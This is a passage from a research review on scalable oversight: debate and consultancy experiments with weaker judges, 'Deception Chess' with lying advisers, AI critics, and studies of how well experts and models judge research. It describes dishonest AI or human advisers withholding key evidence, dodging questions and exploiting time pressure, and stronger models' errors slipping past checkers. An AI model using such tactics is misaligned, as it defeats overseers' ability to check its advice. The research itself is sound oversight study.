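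Suppose an AI recommends a research direction and supplies a rubric of twenty criteria to judge it by. An overseer can probably check whether the proposal meets each criterion, and can strike out any that look silly. But the overseer needs much of the expertise the rubric was supposed to replace to notice that it omits the consideration that would rule out the proposal. For programs, Chen and colleagues ran each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discarded any set that the program failed. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, although only 5–39% of the test sets survived. An overseer could similarly check whether a research rubric would have approved directions that later proved fruitful. This would catch rubrics that are too strict, but catching omissions would also require examples of directions that looked good and failed, and some confidence that the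 next failure will resemble them.

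## Experiments in which a less able judge checks a more able expert

An overseer who can't write a good rubric can still get help from AI systems. Two systems could argue about a proposal, or a second system could criticise it, and the overseer would only have to decide which to believe. Researchers test these arrangements by giving judges questions they can't answer alone and letting them hear from experts, either people or models, who know more but may argue for the wrong answer. Judges have done well when the experts could show them evidence to check for themselves. Results have been much more mixed when the experts' advantage was skill rather than information.

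### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges read both arguments and had a short time to scan the story, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 75% of the time when they saw only the story and some quotations from it, and 72% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. That difference could easily be due to chance.

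In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had to answer questions about a story they could not read. Nineteen people, twelve from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The two debaters had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. On average, they revealed only 3.5% of the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92%, because some of the questions were ambiguous.

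The judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters would have helped. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In consultancy, the most common problem was a dishonest expert keeping the crucial passage from the judge, which a more skilful expert would presumably do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

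In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges of these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% for people who saw only the question. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also do better as training makes the debaters stronger.

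This is evidence for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the theory of debate had to assume. But the evidence comes from a setting that suits debate unusually well.

### Hidden text and hidden skill

A quotation from the story serves as a certificate: the judge doesn't have to trust the debater who supplies it, because software has confirmed that the words are in the text. The judge still has to interpret the passage, but any adult reader can do that. The debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story, and a few well-chosen quotations could remove most of that advantage.

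Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't tell. They also point out that stronger models may know things from training that no tool can easily cite or verify. An expert's intuition has the same problem. For example, a doctor may think a patient looks seriously ill before any test shows why, and have nothing to quote in support.

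A group at OpenAI had already moved away from hidden texts for a similar reason. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates about physics that led to the problem of obfuscated arguments. The group had tried questions about texts in 2019, but preferred puzzles that used concepts the judge found unfamiliar and confusing. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Judges could see the whole puzzle, and the debaters' advantage was understanding the physics. The group wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Informal debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

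Barnes and colleagues dropped one puzzle about the behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The group wrote that they didn't expect debate to work when an expert has evidence that something is true but doesn't know why. Dropping the puzzle was sensible for people trying to fix the rules of debate on the easiest cases, but it means their experiments left out the kind of knowledge that the objection from intuition is about.

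In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap directly. Models served as both debaters and judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model. One co-author, Rohin Shah, had earlier used Ramanujan as an objection to factored cognition.

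When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges who read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering the question alone. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In a version where the consultant chose its own side, the judge found it just as convincing when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In the matching version of debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice.

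These results suggest that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from passing on text the judge lacked. They don't prove that debate fails when the expert's advantage is skill, because no humans acted as judges and nobody had trained the models to judge debates or to win them.

### Chess with dishonest advisers

Chess is a good way to test a gap in skill. Both players can see the whole board, so no information is hidden. Strong players rely heavily on a trained sense of which positions are promising, which develops under good conditions by Kahneman and Klein's standards. Experimenters can also check the expert's advice afterwards with chess programs, which now play far better than any human.

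In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, suggested using chess to find out whether people could get useful help with alignment from an AI they don't trust. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three stronger players give advice, but two of them secretly want the weak player to lose. The weak player knows that some of the advisers are lying, but not which ones.

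*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game of this kind, played among members of the forum LessWrong. Zane organised the game and was the honest adviser. Zane roughly estimated the ratings at 800–900 for the player, 1500–1600 for the advisers, and 1200–1300 for the computer opponent. Over about two and a half hours, the four people discussed each move in an online chat, and the player won.

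However, the player hadn't worked out whom to trust. At the end, he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser, as that liar had earned his trust by suggesting mostly good moves in the first half of the game. At one point Zane mistakenly recommended an aggressive queen move, and this liar talked the player into a quieter move, which was the best one available. Later Zane suggested pushing a pawn to reach a simpler position that White would win, but the others were suspicious because it looked like a sacrifice, and the player chose something else. The liar's correction of Zane's queen move helped the player win, and Zane pointed out that a hostile AI wouldn't make that sort of slip.

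The other liar kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. He explained afterwards that he couldn't withdraw it because no one had shown a sequence of moves that refuted it, and an honest adviser wouldn't give way just because two suspected liars disagreed. An honest expert with an unpopular intuition would have behaved much the same way, so the judge couldn't learn much from his persistence.

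In the second game, the gap in skill was larger, with a player new to chess and advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. This time the player lost. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they talked about general strategy instead. The honest adviser found it harder to justify suggestions this way, because a dishonest adviser can appeal to general principles just as easily. One commenter saw this as a reason to doubt debate altogether, since the right move depends on details of the position that the weaker player can't assess.

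The decisive mistake, however, was simple. A liar suggested capturing a rook with a knight, which allowed the opponent to take the player's queen on the next move. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and made the capture immediately. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying and hadn't realised there were two liars. A more experienced player, or the same player with a few more minutes, could probably have checked the warning by looking at the board. The game therefore also shows that time pressure can make a short, explicit check useless.

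Two games with different players, one won and one lost, are too few to show how often good advice wins. The organisers also ran no control games with no advisers or only honest ones. The beginner's confusion about chess notation may have affected the result, though one commenter argued that people supervising an AI will also be confused about basic things, and that preventing such errors is part of an honest adviser's job. Zane had planned a series of separate chess puzzles, but later wrote that the project never got beyond the two games.

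No larger version with human judges seems to have appeared. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) ran 14 settings of 20 games each, in which four AI agents chose moves together. A single deceptive agent could turn the group's usual advantage into a losing position. All the agents were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a weaker judge would do.

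Commenters on the games suggested using single positions where strong players agree on the best move and weak players can't see why. This would give more data per hour, and the judge couldn't identify the liars by watching how their earlier advice turned out. In another proposed experiment, without deception, a person would receive advice from two chess programs without knowing which was stronger. The experimenter would measure how close the person's results came to those of the stronger program. The two programs might hardly differ on most moves, so the person would have to recognise the few positions where the choice mattered.

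*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that a superhuman program's evaluation gives the move it prefers but not the chess ideas behind it. The program can list the moves it expects to follow, but *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that most players often can't follow these sequences. The first paper therefore looks for ideas that hold after the recommended move but not after an alternative. It tests whether those ideas separate good positions from bad ones, and doesn't try to reproduce the program's own reasoning. Such explanations could teach a player a lot, but a player who accepts one still relies on the program's record of winning, because the explanation may leave out the detail that makes the move work.

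### When the judge begins by trusting the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues report that judges in the story debates initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Overseers will rarely be so neutral about an AI that is usually right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people know that a model is usually, but not always, right. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model about it, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

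People were right 55% of the time before questioning the model and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. On average, the conversations raised the odds they gave the model's answer by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. People could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but questioning the model still tended to make them more confident in its wrong answers.

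Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers, a very short form of debate. This made them more sceptical. They did better than the other participants on the questions that the model got wrong, but they also moved less towards its answers overall. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no reliable overall benefit. The extra scepticism could still be worthwhile for an overseer looking for a rare but dangerous mistake, because its value depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

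Some people did catch the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information from several questions, or both. But in 20, the model simply gave the correct answer during the conversation.

In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and some also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones, perhaps because people who look for support for a plausible answer can usually find some.

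Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works as long as people know some things that the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

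The study didn't plant a false belief in anyone, and it used models that are now several generations old. Its comparison with simple deference still matters because nobody knows how often an AI's recommendations of research directions are right. An overseer therefore can't tell whether checking the advice leads to better or worse decisions than accepting it.

### Critiques written by AI

A list of flaws is a simpler aid for a judge than a debate between two opposing cases. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also compared how well the same model could produce a good answer, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what is wrong with a bad one. The comparison suggested that even large models may detect flaws that they can't or don't put into words. Such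 a model has something like tacit knowledge. It could still give the answer a low score, but the overseer would have no stated flaw to check.

Later work found that critiques also help people find mistakes in code, although the critic sometimes invents problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which a model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers when the explanations were convincing.

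*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. The questions were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it differed from the strong model in skill rather than access to information. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%.

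The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, and they didn't reject many more correct ones. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked the answer much less once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's opinion as testimony when they should have tested it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it evaluates answers better than the judge does and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. They note that five pairings can't establish a general rule.

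Whether the judge can test an objection probably matters as well. On the puzzles, a critic could point to a grid that the proposed rule got wrong. On the programming problems, it could supply an input that made the program fail. A judge who could never have solved the problem can still follow the rule on one grid or trace the program on one input. Such objections are checkable proof of a flaw, and they make a gap in skill behave more like the gap in the story debates. An objection that a research direction is nearly exhausted usually gives the judge nothing comparable to test, so the judge can only treat it as testimony.

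### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

As AI systems improve, the critics will get better, but so will the work they have to criticise. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques and that their own answers were harder to criticise.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this more systematically by having 15 models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the checkers caught a much smaller share of its errors and were only slightly better at recognising its correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found no predictable relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often checkers caught a wrong answer, so the stronger models' errors were probably harder to catch because they looked more plausible,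 not because they occurred on harder problems.

In one comparison of two models from the same family, the 27-billion-parameter model gave more correct answers than the 9-billion-parameter model. After a checker filtered out the answers it marked as wrong, the gap shrank by about three quarters, largely because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. When a strong model had written the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a far smaller model, especially on the easiest and hardest problems.

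Suppose a weak model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a reviewer catches 32 of them. A stronger model makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer catches just 2. In this invented example, 8 errors get through in both cases, so a better model can leave a reviewer with as many undetected errors as before. The reviewer may also come to trust the stronger model more, because nearly everything they check turns out to be fine.

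*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers how far a chain of overseers could reduce this problem, with each one supervising a somewhat stronger system. Every link has to hold, so the chance that a chain of $n$ links succeeds is the product of the chances for each link:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}p_j.$$

If each of the three links in a chain of overseers holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds about 73% of the time. Adding links can still help, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap in ability. The study tested oversight in four games, including debate and the detection of hidden weaknesses in code, and measured the gaps on the Elo scale, also used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one in a direct contest. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the chains succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points above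 the first overseer. Success rates varied a lot between games and were highest in debate.

### Questions with a known answer

Experimenters can measure a judge's accuracy only if they know the right answer, which affects the questions they choose. For the story debates, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which all readers with unlimited time agreed. Even then, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment thought about one in ten was completely ambiguous. Judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest problems that a program could still score, and they call it an open hypothesis that their findings extend to fuzzier work. The OpenAI group wanted physics puzzles with one clearly right answer.

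These choices are reasonable, but they remove most questions that resemble strategic advice. On such questions, good researchers often disagree even with unlimited time, and no author has marked the correct option. The selection also favours questions where an expert can say why an answer is right, unlike the slinky puzzle.

Chess is unusual because a program can score answers that experts often can't explain. An experiment with a few hundred positions, judges of different strengths, and both honest and dishonest advisers would therefore test the reply much better than another set of reading questions. It still wouldn't test advice about research, because chess has fixed rules and every strong player has had feedback from thousands of games.

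A commenter on the chess games suggested a partial substitute for a known answer when the advice is about research. An AI would predict which research direction a person would find promising after a day's thought, and the person would then spend the day thinking. Experimenters could score the prediction within a reasonable time, and they could test whether debate or critiques bring the person's quick opinion closer to the considered one. But the considered opinion could still be wrong. If a research director has misjudged a field for years, another day's thought may not change that, and the experimenters would score advice as correct when it repeated the mistake.

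## Studies of how well people and models recognise good research

Conferences and funding bodies keep records of how researchers judge one another's papers and plans. Some have sent the same work to two groups of experts to see whether they would reach the same decision, and others have checked years later what became of the work. Leike argued that research is easier to evaluate than to do, but academic review was the example he was least sure of. Carlsmith thought people would at first need to evaluate AI research only as well as top human experts could, so it matters how well experts do now.

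### Three judgments behind one score

Suppose a team wants to spend a year training AI systems on a new kind of feedback, and a small pilot experiment suggests that it helps. A reviewer can check the pilot result by rerunning the pilot, and the year of work will probably show whether the method works on larger systems. Deciding whether the project is worth a year that the team could spend on something else takes a holistic judgment, and the question would remain open even if the method worked.

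A verdict on research usually mixes these judgments. In 2014, reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave each paper one main score, from 1 for trivial, wrong or already known work to 10 for "a seminal paper for the ages". Two reviewers could therefore give different scores because one found a mistake, or because they agreed on the facts but disagreed about what matters. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), earlier work found that reviews written by models concentrate on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

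### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS organisers have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees, in 2014 and 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence had run. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment.

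| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, since random decisions in 2021 would have reversed about 77% of the acceptances. But about half of the accepted papers got in because of which committee happened to read them. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise at another machine learning conference, ICLR, and its simulation for 2021 matches the NeurIPS figure.

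The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other set picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. The committees also considered what would interest a broad audience, which may have made their choices more subjective. Still, choosing a research direction is more like picking the best few papers than deciding which ones are good enough.

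Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of papers with split decisions what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had disagreed about the value of the work. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Of the 203 papers with split decisions, the organisers eventually rejected four because of a fatal flaw, so undetected fatal errors explain few of the disagreements.

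A separate survey that year asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer, so haste or unfamiliarity can't be the main reason they disagreed.

### Did the scores predict which papers would matter?

Cortes and Lawrence modeled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

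$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score that a paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27. Once Cortes and Lawrence had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They call this half of the variation subjective, but it also includes anything true that only one reviewer noticed, such as a broken proof.

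Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use.

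Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the rejected papers. The correlation between scores and citations for these papers was 0.22, and one of them later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

That conclusion may be a little harsh. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the lack of correlation among accepted papers largely to their narrow range of scores. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who plays best in a professional basketball league because nearly everyone there is tall, though height helps a great deal in getting in. But a laboratory choosing among several strong proposals has already rejected the bad ones, so the scores may be of little help there too.

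### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, so their task is closer to assessing a research direction. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications. Neither their scores nor their written critiques showed any agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

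Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that all of these applications had eventually won funding, some immediately and others after revision. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers couldn't separate good proposals from excellent ones, but not whether they could have spotted hopeless ones. Agreement was still low in another experiment with a wider range of quality, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding.

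Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes Pier and colleagues' surprise that the reviewers in their study were each "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. This complicates decomposed oversight, because listing a proposal's weaknesses splits the judgment into parts, but the reviewers listed different weaknesses and had no common rule for combining them.

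Discussion brought grant reviewers closer to others on their own panel, but not to other panels reviewing the same proposals. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. An overseer who sees several advisers converge after a debate should therefore ask whether a second group would have converged on the same answer.

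Agreement between reviewers varies at other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a European Union scheme, found very high agreement even between reviewers' independent assessments. So low agreement isn't inevitable, but nobody seems to have a reliable way to avoid it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement depended on the reviewers' experience, expertise, similarity to each other and many other factors. Most of the effects were small.

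Reviewers find it easier to agree about what is bad than about what is good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications and only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of this gap may be a statistical effect, because if few applications are judged worth funding, even reviewers who score at random will mostly agree on rejections.

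### What disagreement shows

If every paper had a right decision, one committee would be wrong whenever two committees disagreed. A disagreement rate of 23% would then mean that committees err on at least 11.5% of papers on average. The error rate could be much higher, because two committees can also make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. Such committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. A developer could likewise build an AI reviewer that always gives the same paper the same score, but this consistency alone would be no reason to trust the scores.

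But there may be no right decision. One reviewer may care about theory and another about practical use, so they can disagree about a paper without either being wrong. *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review* points out that funders even want some disagreement, because no single reviewer knows a whole field.

The remedy for disagreement among reviewers depends on its cause. If their scores are merely noisy, averaging more of them helps, though each additional reviewer helps less. If reviewers want different things from the research, somebody has to decide what it is for before judging proposals. If no reviewer can tell which proposals will succeed, neither remedy helps. Studies of reviewing can't cleanly separate these causes because they rarely observe what the rejected work would have achieved. Learning that requires carrying out both the ideas reviewers liked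 and the ones they didn't.

### Ratings before and after someone tries the idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea about language models. Of these ideas, 19 came from researchers and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas came from the team's 2024 study, in which expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the AI's ideas as more novel. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

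The table gives the average ratings of these 43 ideas on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI's ideas scored higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although these final differences were too small to be statistically reliable when each idea was given one average score. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas on every measure. For most measures, an idea's rating beforehand was only weakly related to its rating afterwards, and for excitement the relationship was moderately negative among the AI's ideas.

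The written reviews help to explain the change. Beforehand, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and rated how good it would be if it did. One wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run, or had not been compared with obvious rivals.

The AI's ideas lost a full point on novelty, even though running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the second group of reviewers looked more closely at earlier work, or disappointment with the results affected their other ratings. In either case, scoring each quality separately didn't make the reviewers' judgments fully independent.

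The AI may have learned to write ideas that sound good. A person who proposes a project has often ruled out the versions that plainly won't work, so a polished human proposal is some evidence of thought, but a model may produce the polish without the thought. Si and colleagues' data fit this explanation but don't test it. Their study also covers only new ways of prompting language models, and the AI system that generated the ideas is now several generations old. The study's clearest finding is that expert enthusiasm can be a poor guide to how a project will turn out, even when the project takes only about three weeks of work.

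### Models that forecast which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) later trained GPT-4.1 to make this forecast in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of methods that one paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The model read descriptions of both methods and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks. After training on 6,000 pairs, and with the ability to search older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

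Twenty-five researchers, five on each topic, also judged 45 pairs about language technology. The trained model got 29 right, while a majority vote of the five experts got 22, about what guessing would get. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, raises the experts' score to 27, two below the model's. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each question, so while it is fair to say that they did badly, it is less clear how far the model is ahead of a good expert who has a day to think.

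Wen and colleagues got the 77% by training the model only on which idea won. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the reasoning available for training was poor. This result bears on the objection from intuition because the more accurate version gave no reasons. An overseer couldn't check its forecasts step by step, but could check its record on hundreds of resolved cases.

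That record covers a narrow kind of success. Winning on benchmarks doesn't make a method important, and most failed ideas never reach a published paper. Wen and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by testing on 35 unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' research. Accuracy on these projects was 63.6%, which is still useful for deciding what to try first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on the same kind of comparison. It has the same limits because it takes the winners from public leaderboards.

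In the natural sciences, experts looked better than models at judging which results they could predict. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked people and models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14–26% of the time and the experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' stayed near 20% however confident they were. Advisers who are usually wrong can therefore still help an overseer if they can tell which of their predictions are likely to be right. The models came from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have improved.

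More recent models are very good at choosing experiments when they get a score as feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing time a model or human expert needs to reach a given score on one of eight AI research problems. The model or expert proposes experiments, and a separate AI system programs and runs them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the experts who tried each task (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months.

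This is strong evidence for the reply within its scope. Nobody has to share or even understand the model's feel for a promising experiment, because they can tell from the final score whether the experiments worked. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problem in their definition of research taste, but their test doesn't cover it, because they set the problems themselves and chose ones with quick feedback.

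### Models trained or tested on taste

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to judge which research is worth pursuing, using citations as the measure. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did about as well on papers published after the training period. It was also good at predicting which papers had higher review scores and which attracted more attention online.

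No human experts took the test, so the study doesn't show whether the model's taste is better than theirs. The model also may not have learned what makes research valuable, because citations, reviews and online attention all measure how a community receives a paper. A crowded topic will attract more citations than a neglected one even if the neglected one matters more. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. They also found that the improvement held up when they compared papers linked to the same researcher or on similar topics, so it didn't come only from favouring certain researchers or topics.

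They then trained another model to propose ideas, using a trained judge to reward it. Three other language models preferred the ideas it proposed after training to those it proposed before in about four out of five cases. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which is a serious gap given Si and colleagues' results, because the training may have rewarded ideas for sounding good.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid using citations to judge research because, they argue, citations reflect a laboratory's visibility and a journal's prestige more than quality. They showed models a project's goal and results so far, with two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. Eight models saw each pair in both orders and picked the authors' choice both times in 45% to 67.5%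 of 80 cases, compared with 25% expected from random answers. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order picked the authors' choice 61% of the time, where chance was 50%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, so the test measures only whether models share researchers' preferences.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge models' proposals against the choices of whole research communities. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. In their ideas, the proposals resembled the human papers only about 18% as closely as those papers resembled one another. The models often found the same problems as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach.

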